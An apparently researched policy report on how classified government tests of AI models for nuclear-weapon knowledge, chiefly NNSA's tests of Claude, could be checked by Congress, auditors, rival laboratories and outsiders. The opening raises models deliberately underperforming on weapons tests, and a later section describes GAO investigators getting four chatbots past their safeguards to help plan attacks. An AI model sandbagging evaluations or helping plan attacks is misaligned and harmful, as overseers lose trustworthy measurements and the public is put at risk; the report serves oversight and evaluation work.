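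None of this evidence shows a model failing a weapons test on purpose and unprompted. But it gives readers a reason to ask whether the government's testers could see the model's reasoning. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning, but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said publicly what NNSA's testers see.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, has a different reason to doubt a clean result. She was criticising Anthropic's nuclear classifier, the subject of *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). She regards the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a bomb as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier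 has nothing to protect.

If a model contains no secret nuclear information, it will pass any test for it, even a bad one. A clean result may therefore show that the information was missing, not that the testers' questions were good.

One reply is that missing data is good news, because a user who wants help with a weapon fails either way. This seems correct for the model that NNSA tested, and it is a large point in favor of the public verdict.

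A second reply is that a model might work out dangerous facts from public ones, as the student John Aristotle Phillips and the writer Howard Morland did. If that is possible, Khlaaf's premise that there is nothing to find without secrets is too strong. NNSA's tests are supposed to show whether current models can do this well enough to matter, but the public doesn't know the answer.

Her objection leaves out that the classifier also sorts conversations by what the user appears to want. It could therefore pick out someone trying to build a weapon even if Claude's answers are useless.

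Her point is harder to answer for the next model. A new version may have learned from more data, and a user may give it web search or paste in documents that the tested version never had. A clean result on a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is poor evidence that the same test would detect that knowledge in another model. Chemists check that a test works by running a positive control, a sample that they know contains the substance. Weapons testers could do something similar by giving their questions to a model that has the relevant information in front of it, or to a cleared person who doesn't specialize in weapons. If they have done so, they could say so without revealing any questions.

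### Whether they found no unacceptable risk

How much a clean result should reassure people depends on what share of dangerous models the test would catch. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of the 900 harmless ones and clears the other 810. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous then depends on how many of the 100 dangerous models the test also clears.

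| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models among those it clears | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 820 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 40 of 850 | 4.7% |
| 30% | 70 of 880 | 8.0% |

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any test, passing a good test cuts that chance to about an eighth, while passing a weak one hardly changes it. The 10% is made up, and a reader who thinks current models are very unlikely to be dangerous should use a lower figure. The good test would still lower the chance much more than the weak one.

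These numbers apply only if the reader knows the result was clean. The company in the example said only that experts had evaluated the model and that it had then deployed it. If it would have released the model with "appropriate safeguards" whatever the test showed, its statement is no evidence that the model is safe, and the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 10%. If developers held back half of the models that the better test flagged, 55 of the 910 models released would be dangerous, or about 6%. Readers therefore need to know whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

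"Unacceptable" also needs a definition. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. The Next Web reports that the thresholds for the hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order are classified, as is the benchmark. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

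Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it. But they would lose nothing by confirming that they had set it in advance.

The word "evaluated" on its own also leaves unclear which type of risk was tested. It could refer to whether a model is safe for cleared staff to use or to whether it would help a stranger build a bomb. Axios described the aim of Anthropic's work with NNSA as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, but NNSA's red teaming did cover dangerous nuclear information.

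There is good reason to trust NNSA's verdicts on nuclear weapons, because the agency has no commercial interest in approving a dangerous model and exists partly to stop others from getting those weapons. The case for trust is weaker for the framework that the White House oversees. According to a Cato Institute commentary (2026), secrecy there lets people suspect cronyism both when the government approves a model and when it restricts one. These suspicions can persist without evidence because officials have published nothing that would refute them.

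### Whether the developer heard and acted

Outsiders can check this premise better than the others, because some of what a developer does is visible. Besides running the nuclear classifier on Claude conversations, Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. This is good evidence that NNSA's advice led to action, but it doesn't show that a finding about any particular model did.

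A company's public action after a classified test may be unrelated to the test. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because its own testing had shown how good the model was at hacking, and it said in a footnote that its safety policy had not required the restriction. A reader who knew only that government experts had tested the model and that the company had then limited its release could easily have concluded that the experts' findings led to the restriction.

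"Appropriate" is also the company's own judgement. The testers may have recommended something stricter, or nothing. Companies in other industries have presented worrying results as reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug maker Merck, which obscured safety data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

In the developer's favour, the government would know if a company ignored a serious warning. The June directive that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models shows that officials can act quickly when they are worried. Their silence after a launch is therefore some evidence that they were satisfied. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the testers' report reached somebody with the power to act and whether that person understood it.

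### When secrecy keeps people safer

Publishing scores could help an adversary choose a model, so officials could accept every objection above and still have a good reason to publish only one sentence.

The argument for keeping test scores secret is strongest for nuclear weapons. An attacker who wants a model for hacking can try several and see which one breaks in. Someone without expertise who asks several models about weapon design will get confident answers and have no way to tell which is right. That person could use a published government score to decide which model to trust.

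Officials who want to hide a bad result must say just as little about the good ones. If NNSA published reassuring details about nine models and said nothing about the tenth, the tenth would stand out. The public therefore learns nothing from a verdict written this way, because the wording is the same whatever the testers found.

But this reasoning applies only to the result. Details that officials settle before the test starts can't reveal the result, and these include most of what is missing from Anthropic's nuclear paragraph. The total time spent could hint at it, because testers may stay longer when they find something interesting, but they could publish the planned time instead. Publishing these details might teach a foreign intelligence service a little about how seriously the United States takes these tests, but it is hard to see how that would help anyone build a weapon.

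McCaslin and colleagues have tried to separate sensitive details from harmless ones for chemical and biological tests. They consulted biosecurity experts, test providers and people familiar with the tests at major AI companies, and changed or dropped reporting criteria that these people flagged as potentially sensitive. Under the 28 criteria that remained, a developer can black out most of an example question, and can omit other dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared three companies' model reports with the criteria, partly to learn which are hard to meet. Nuclear secrecy law is stricter, so NNSA could not meet some of the 28, but nobody seems to have published which ones.

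The argument that naming a dangerous model helps attackers also fails when they can easily discover the danger themselves, as they can with hacking ability. It is weak for a model that the developer has withdrawn, since nobody can be steered towards it. It is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's public warnings about DeepSeek's models, which Budd praised. DeepSeek can't recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them later, so if naming a dangerous model helps attackers, it should help them most in this case. The government evidently decided that the warnings were worth the risk.

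## Who inside government can check the verdict

An official with the right clearance could answer most of the five questions by comparing the classified report with the developer's statement. Several US government bodies already have that report or can demand it, but fewer employ anyone who could judge whether the test was any good.

| Body | What it could check | Public sign that it has |
|---|---|---|
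| Congressional committees | Date, version, match between summary and result, developer's response | A senator has described one classified test; others have asked for the standards |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The same, and the quality of the test if it brings in specialists | It has tested chatbots itself, which is a different exercise |
| Energy and Defense inspectors general | Date, version, match, and whether the agency delivered its finding | Unclear |
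| A second weapons laboratory | Quality of the test | Unclear |
| Other agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce | Version and quality of the test | Joint red-teaming exercises |
| CAISI | Version, match, developer's response | Anthropic was to send it a report on Claude Opus 4.6 |

### Congress

Members of Congress are allowed to see classified information without a background investigation because they hold office. Their aides need clearances, and the committees that oversee secret programmes employ some cleared aides. The armed services committees oversee both NNSA and the NSA. The intelligence committees also oversee the NSA, and the law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. It is debatable whether testing a company's chatbot is an intelligence activity.

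Committee aides with security clearances could read NNSA's report on a Claude model, note the date and the version tested, and compare the report's conclusion with the system card. They could then ask Anthropic what it changed. Judging the test questions would be harder, because committees rarely employ weapons designers, though the laboratories sometimes lend them scientists.

Senator Warner's remark about Mythos shows that the head of the NSA has told at least one member of Congress the result of a classified test. But that exercise tested the government's networks and did not assess whether the model was safe to release.

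Other members on the relevant committees say they know little. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and the Armed Services committees. In August 2026 she led four Democratic colleagues in protesting "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their letter asks for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, 2026). Gillibrand may still have read a secret account of the standards, since she could not repeat it publicly and might want an unclassified one to quote.

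The senators also argued, CyberScoop reported, that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures" when it uses powers Congress has delegated. This is a good argument about export controls, which the administration had used against Anthropic, but a weaker one about the NSA's tests, which are voluntary and rest on an executive order. According to MeriTalk, the administration had not publicly said who had seen its testing framework.

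Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, also wrote to the Treasury Secretary on 5 August about federal oversight of models that companies have built but not released (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why CAISI had removed documentation about its agreements with developers. That documentation could have shown outsiders what the testers are entitled to receive. He asked for a reply by 1 September. Any replies to these letters may have been private.

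Senators can also question the developers directly. A March letter posted on another Senate website (U.S. Senate, 2026) asked AI companies which models they had given the Defense Department and on what kind of computer systems, and offered a classified courier for answers about secrecy levels. Senators could use the same approach to find out whether NNSA tested the released version of a Claude model, since Anthropic presumably knows which version it provided.

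Nobody has to answer a letter from a member of Congress. Committees can issue subpoenas, but normally only with the support of the chair or the majority, and Gillibrand, Khanna and Warner were all in the minority in 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will then chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety. Her committee could ask NNSA for the results in a closed session if its members and aides had the necessary access, but they could tell the public only what officials agreed to release. Members have more freedom to speak than a cleared engineer because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a hearing or debate, though their own chamber can still discipline them.

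### Auditors

GAO has a legal right to the records of most federal agencies. It has audited the nuclear weapons programme for decades with cleared staff, and often writes both a classified report and a shorter public version. Intelligence agencies have resisted its requests more than other agencies have.

Inspectors general work inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Energy Department's inspector general covers NNSA, and the Defense Department and the NSA each have their own. They can see nearly all of their department's records. The Defense Secretary may stop an audit that touches on intelligence or war plans if necessary to protect national security, but must then tell Congress.

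An auditor doesn't need to understand weapon design to establish when a test took place, which copy of the model the testers used, and whether the company's summary matches the report. Auditors can also trace the finding through the agency to see who received it and whether anyone checked that the developer had responded. They usually compare what an agency did with what it was supposed to do, and President Biden's 2024 memorandum set a 120-day deadline for NNSA that they can check. If NNSA has a written test plan, auditors could also check whether the testers followed it.

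The quality of the test is harder to judge, and auditors would have to borrow specialists to do it. It is unclear whether either inspector general has looked at AI tests. There would probably be a public record of a finished audit, because inspectors general often publish the titles of classified reports.

GAO also has more requests than its staff can handle at once. In March 2026 it accepted Representative August Pfluger's request to study how violent extremists use AI, but it could not start until staff finished other work, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*.

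### GAO's own test of four chatbots

GAO normally audits government programmes, but Hassan asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools. It published its covert study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO chose the four platforms from survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators posed as ordinary users and, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), used the consumer versions available that spring: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

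The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They then checked the plans with experts and visited some of the places named. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge of the work, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander told them a device would detonate. FedScoop described both grid plans as drone attacks, but WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one relied on firearms. Their checks also showed that one plan put roads in the wrong place, another overlooked high walls, and a proposed date did not match any scheduled event.

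GAO published 61 pages, including the companies' replies, and labelled the platforms A to D. Walsh said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work.

The companies used the published details to argue with GAO. Anthropic objected that without a baseline, nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added to what a person could find anyway. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its study, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. OpenAI complained that readers could not always tell which details had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer Astra model, which refused more of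 them, but nobody outside the company had verified that result.

Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and, in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". Its complaints are fair, but they apply equally to the nuclear paragraph in its own system cards.

GAO's study did not check a classified result. GAO did not audit NNSA or any other testing agency, its scenarios were not nuclear, and, unlike many government testers, it worked with the safeguards on. If NNSA had tested the same version of Claude and found that it knew nothing useful about weapon design, GAO's study would neither support nor contradict that finding. The study does undermine a company's assurance that its safeguards are appropriate, since a patient user got past them on every platform. To check the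 classified result, GAO would have to examine NNSA's files, which is closer to the work it normally does.

### A second weapons laboratory

The nuclear weapons laboratories already review each other's secret work. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so it relies on the laboratories' judgement that its existing weapons would work. Every year, Los Alamos and Livermore each assess the warheads they are responsible for, using data from dismantled weapons, experiments and computer simulations. Specialists from the other laboratory make their own assessment with their own simulation programs, and the two sides try to explain any differences. Red teams also challenge the conclusions. The laboratory directors then report to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, and the law requires their reports to reach the president and Congress unaltered.

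The reviewers in this system have the necessary clearances and knowledge, and some professional rivalry with the people they review. But the two laboratories depend on the same agency for money and learned much of their science from the same old test data, so they may share some mistakes.

An AI test could use the same approach. Livermore could write the questions and mark the model's answers, and Los Alamos could mark the same answers without seeing Livermore's marks. This would show how often the experts agree, but it wouldn't reveal a subject that Livermore forgot to ask about. To find such gaps, Los Alamos would need to write its own questions and red-team the same copy of the model.

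In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a test that caught 60% of the dangerous ones still let 40 through. If a second laboratory ran an equally accurate but independent test, and officials cleared only the models that passed both, 16 dangerous models would get through. The chance that a cleared model was dangerous would fall from 4.7% to about 2.1%, but the number of harmless models wrongly flagged would rise from 90 to 171. The gain would be much smaller if the second laboratory reused the first one's questions.

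It is unclear whether any laboratory has reviewed another's AI test in this way. Ten Energy Department laboratories belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, so there are plenty of possible reviewers. The taskforce's joint exercises help members share methods, but people who design a test together are not well placed to review it.

A contractor runs Livermore, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) grades the contractor's work each year to decide how much of its fee to pay. In its published *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which covers the year to September 2025, NNSA credits Livermore's experts with helping to shape a methodology that "transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks". This could well be a method for testing models such as Claude, but in that sentence NNSA doesn't name a model, company or test, or say whether another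 laboratory reviewed the method. NNSA also credits the experts with helping to find ways for the government to adopt large language models.

NNSA discloses more elsewhere in the document. It blacks out some phrases about nuclear weapons but still says that Livermore's cautious approach to certain tests for the W87-1 warhead could raise costs and needs careful review. If the agency can publicly criticize secret work on a named warhead, it could probably say whether a second laboratory had checked its AI tests.

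### Other agencies, and Anthropic's own report

Agencies in the taskforce could check whether the others had tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. An agency that had got past a model's refusals in a hacking test would notice if the nuclear testers had given up sooner, and could share its method. Fewer agencies could judge the model's answers in the nuclear test, because access to Restricted Data is largely confined to the Energy and Defense departments. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, for example, would be much better placed to check a biology test than a nuclear one.

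CAISI is unusual in dealing with both the companies and the agencies. Anthropic was to give CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report on Claude Opus 4.6, the document its executives relied on when they decided the model did not need stricter safeguards. The public card summarizes that evidence. With the fuller report, the two institutes could check whether the card left out anything important, whether Anthropic had described the institutes' findings correctly, and whether it had assessed the same version of the model that they had tested.

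For nuclear weapons, the comparison depends on what Anthropic put in the report. If it included the high-level metrics it gets from NNSA, CAISI could ask NNSA whether the figures were right and whether Anthropic had drawn a reasonable conclusion from them. If it left them out, CAISI would learn that the decision on Opus 4.6 had not relied on them. CAISI's staff would need the proper clearances to read NNSA's own report.

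The British institute could do less. The United States and Britain have shared nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement, but the agreement doesn't automatically entitle a civilian AI institute to see that information. The institute's advantage is that it doesn't answer to the White House. After officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing, CAISI might have been able to report a discrepancy only to Anthropic and other agencies.

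### When one agency does everything

When AI models are tested on nuclear knowledge, NNSA supplies the expertise, judges the answers and decides what the developer may be told. The developer then announces the result, and NNSA is also the body best able to notice if the announcement is misleading. The NSA combines similar roles in tests of hacking ability.

Officials tend to call this kind of testing independent. In May 2026 Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" in a statement quoted by Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The testers are independent of the companies, which is important because companies have a financial stake in the results, but they are not independent of the agency that designed the test. Even an honest specialist who forgot to ask about a subject will probably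 forget it again when reviewing the results.

The agencies have reasons for keeping the work together. Few people know the answers, and each additional reader could leak them. The need-to-know rule discourages officials from sending a report to somebody just to have it checked. Time is also short, since the June executive order allows at most 30 days. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside groups lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government testers.

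These are good reasons to keep the number of reviewers small, but the stockpile assessments show that some review is possible. The designs of working warheads are at least as sensitive as a chatbot's answers about warheads, and the government has a second laboratory examine those designs every year.

An agency may also have its own interests. Intelligence agencies were using Mythos to look for flaws in government systems, which gave them a reason to want the model available and perhaps to want others not to have it. The three weapons laboratories agreed to use OpenAI's models. An evaluator who is also a customer may understand a model better, but has something to lose from a bad result. NNSA also has a strong interest in being cautious, since it would take much of the blame if a model it had cleared helped somebody build a weapon.

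Budd proposed addressing the concentration of roles by having the NSA and CAISI work together. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would instead give the NSA more to do. Developers would have to hand over their models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA could then compare a company's test results on hacking and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons with its own. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, which would give the agency a way it now lacks to make companies act on its findings. The NSA would have to finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and a developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Any review by a second laboratory would have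 to fit into the same period.

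## Who outside government can check the verdict

People outside government can't read the classified report, and a company that hasn't seen it can't share it. To check a public verdict, outsiders have to rely on government records, their own tests of the model, and whatever the law requires a developer to disclose.

### Asking agencies for records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but several of its nine exemptions could apply to a classified evaluation. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, which includes Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Exemption 4 covers a company's confidential business information, such as details of an unreleased model. An agency may also refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret.

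A requester can sue over a refusal. Judges may read the disputed records in private, but they rarely overrule an agency about what should be secret. A lawsuit can still reveal that a test took place, because the agency normally has to give the court a list that describes each document it is withholding and explains why. The list could include the date and title of a test report.

A Freedom of Information Act request to NNSA would probably have the best chance if it asked for what the agency sent to Anthropic. NNSA removed the classified parts before sending it, so Exemption 1 should not apply. The agency could still withhold its "high-level metrics" as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, or because Anthropic considers them confidential. It would have more trouble justifying withholding the model's name and the month of the test, since agencies must release any part of a record that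 they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The act does not apply to companies, so nobody can use it to get Anthropic's own copy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged the president to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework covers the voluntary tests under the June executive order, so publishing it would probably tell outsiders little about how models are tested for nuclear risks.

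### The legal risk of testing a model yourself

An uncleared researcher who asks a public chatbot nuclear questions risks producing Restricted Data by accident, just as a developer's engineers do. If the researcher first asks the Energy Department to review the questions, officials could classify them, as happened to the student John Aristotle Phillips's bomb design.

Researchers would have some constitutional protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment covers academic research and probably commercial research too, although courts may protect commercial research less. They describe the case of Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project and challenged the requirement for a government licence to teach or publish it. A district court agreed that software was a topic of speech, but the government withdrew before the case could reach the Supreme Court, so the law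 remains unsettled. Encryption has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, so a researcher with a set of bomb questions would be in a weaker position than Bernstein, and few university lawyers would want to test the law with such a case.

### Question sets built from open literature

Several groups have taken the safer course of writing questions using only published science. Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues wrote *NuclearQA* (2023) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) is a newer benchmark of what its subtitle calls "domain-science competence". OpenAI tested its o1 model on two sets of questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The company's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes both sets but doesn't print the questions. Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, produced *The Nuclear Decision-Making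 Benchmark* (2026).

| Question set | Size | What it tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuclearQA (2023) | 100 questions | Nuclear science | Even the best models of the time did "less than satisfactorily" |
| OpenAI, general nuclear knowledge (2024) | 222 multiple-choice questions | Nuclear engineering, mostly topics that matter for non-proliferation | o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20% |
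| OpenAI, expert knowledge (2024) | 87 multiple-choice questions | Harder questions on radiological and nuclear threats | o1 scored 70% |
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026) | 151 scenarios | Policy choices, such as whether to threaten a nuclear strike | Choices varied by model and subject |

The last set is the easiest for outsiders to check, because its creators released the scenarios, the prompts and the models' answers. But its scenarios have no correct answers, and it doesn't measure whether a model could help build a weapon.

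OpenAI's expert set comes closer to that question, but it has only 87 questions, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 80%. Most of the topics concern radioactive sources, sabotage or getting past detectors, and only two concern enrichment or nuclear devices. If Hecla spread the questions evenly across topics, fewer than 20 were about making a nuclear weapon. OpenAI's description of the set doesn't include a human expert's score for comparison.

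OpenAI also had nine specialists, from industry and government, question a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse requests. This is probably the nearest public equivalent of NNSA's red teaming. They held 42 conversations, and OpenAI's final ratings were low risk for 32 and medium for 10. The company had lowered four ratings from high after other experts reviewed the conversations. Only conversations first rated high or above automatically went to more experts, so the review could correct a rating that was too high but was much less likely to catch a dangerous answer that the first expert had underrated.

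OpenAI concluded that, as far as its unclassified tests could show, the released o1 could not meaningfully assist with such weapons. No public set of test questions can cover every step in making a weapon, because the answers for some steps are secret.

A low score on open questions is still reassuring, since a model that fails at basic reactor physics is unlikely to be much use to a bomb-maker. Outsiders can learn much less from a high score, because the model may know only what is in textbooks. As models improve and score higher, these question sets provide much less reassurance.

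### Why WMDP has no nuclear questions

The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. It has no nuclear section, despite its name. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on hacking and 412 on chemistry) that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 questions. The longer version opens with a White House call to investigate radiological and nuclear weapons as well, but doesn't explain why the test omits them.

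The way the test was built suggests a possible reason it leaves out nuclear weapons. Its developers avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked about closely related topics, such as a precursor or a single component. Experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and two more experts judged every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then checked the set against export controls. For nuclear weapons, uncleared experts may not know which facts are still secret. Cleared experts do know, but they could confirm that a question touched on a secret by striking it out. This is a guess, and cost or the developers' own expertise may explain the omission just as well.

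WMDP also left 122 biology questions out of its public set as too sensitive and used them as a private test. Two openly available models got about the same share of the private and public questions right, both before and after researchers tried to erase the models' knowledge of the subject. This suggests that the public questions are a fair stand-in for the sensitive ones, at least in biology. Outsiders could not run the same check on an open set of nuclear questions, because they would need access to classified ones.

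Even a nuclear version of WMDP would be a limited substitute for NNSA's tests. WMDP's creators acknowledge that a model may have memorized the papers the questions are based on, and that choosing the right option does not show the model would give an attacker useful help. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes WMDP as testing hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion" and considers a test of practical laboratory skills far more informative.

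### State disclosure laws

State laws require developers to disclose some information about dangerous models, but developers can disclose only what they have. If NNSA gave Anthropic only a few metrics and some advice, a state can't get the full report from Anthropic.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, a system card can meet this requirement. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon, a danger that Anthropic's scaling policy no longer lists.

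Developers may make "necessary redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, or national security", according to ZwillGen's summary of the statute. They must also describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. That would be better than omitting the information silently, but the rule doesn't cover a company that left NNSA's result out of its system card from the start. It is also debatable whether a test run by the government counts as one of the developer's own assessments.

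The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The ban could in principle cover a public verdict that leaves out a bad result. An analysis by the California Assembly lists changes that weakened the ban, including an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An attorney general who suspected that a system card misrepresented a classified finding would need access to the finding to prove it.

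The duty to report incidents would not reveal a bad test result either. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include actual harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A classified test in which a model gave excellent advice on weapon design would not qualify, because nobody was hurt. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the summary must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

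Employees could be a better source. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that staff who deal with critical safety incidents may report a substantial danger to the state attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation. Lawmakers dropped contractors from this protection, which leaves out many outside red-teamers. State law also can't authorize anyone to pass on classified information, so a cleared employee who described NNSA's finding to the attorney general would risk federal prosecution. An uncleared colleague could lawfully report that the company had ignored a government warning.

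New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including on redactions, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's records with its public statements, but Illinois can't order a federal agency to open its files or give the auditor a clearance. Some state officials hold federal clearances, mostly for work on terrorism, but these do not entitle them to see Restricted Data.

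### The European Union

European regulators have more power over developers than any American state has. Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, examine a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

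Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. The Code's safety chapter treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as one of four kinds of risk that signatories must always assess. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, which they may redact only where national security law requires it, and the public gets at most a summary.

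Anthropic has to tell the EU's AI Office something about nuclear risks. The office could ask which version of a Claude model NNSA tested, when, and what Anthropic changed afterwards, but it could not obtain the classified report. The United States shares nuclear weapons information only with certain allies under special agreements, and none of these covers an EU technology regulator. Anthropic may also have to withhold the high-level metrics if NNSA's terms forbid passing them to a foreign body.

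### The White House accord's auditor

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement.

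The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is different from judging how dangerous a model is. At Anthropic, an auditor could confirm that the nuclear classifier is running and that somebody reads its alerts without learning whether NNSA's list of warning signs was adequate. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what companies should monitor, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

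Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The company therefore chooses its own auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four points requires the company to publish the findings or the government to give the auditor a security clearance.

A diligent auditor could still answer questions that the public can't. The company's files should show which version of the model the company gave the government, what the government reported back, and what the engineers did in response. The auditor could compare the system card with NNSA's summary, but not with the classified report behind it.

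### What each outsider can check today

Journalists have done the most to establish that classified evaluations take place, beginning with the Axios report on NNSA's first test. They rely on companies that choose to talk and on officials who may be breaking rules by talking, so their accounts can conflict, as they did over the Mythos test.

Academics can compare what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company one point for each item it discloses. Anthropic gets three points on the first 18 items, which concern training data. On one item, a company also gets credit for saying that a contract forbids it to answer. A similar rule would suit nuclear tests, because Anthropic has never said whether it withholds NNSA's metrics by choice or under orders. These scores show whether a company has made a statement, but usually not whether it is true.

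Independent evaluators can attack the public version's safeguards, as GAO did, and see whether they hold. Rival developers can do the same, and any whose models NNSA has also tested know what kind of feedback the agency gives. They have a motive to expose each other's failures, but each also has a relationship with the government to protect.

| Outsider | Did the test take place? | Did it use the released model? | Was it a good test? | Does the summary match the result? | Did the developer act? |
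|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and records requesters | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Only through a leak | Sometimes |
| Academics and independent evaluators | No | No | No, but they can run open question sets | No | Partly, by attacking the safeguards |
| Rival developers | No | No | A little, if NNSA tested their models too | No | Partly, by attacking the safeguards |
| Auditor under the accord, once hired | Yes | Yes | No | Only against what the developer received | Yes |
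| California officials | Perhaps, in an investigation | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by asking the developer | Yes | No | Only if the developer may share what it received | Yes |
| General public | Usually on the company's word | No | No | No | Only what is visible |

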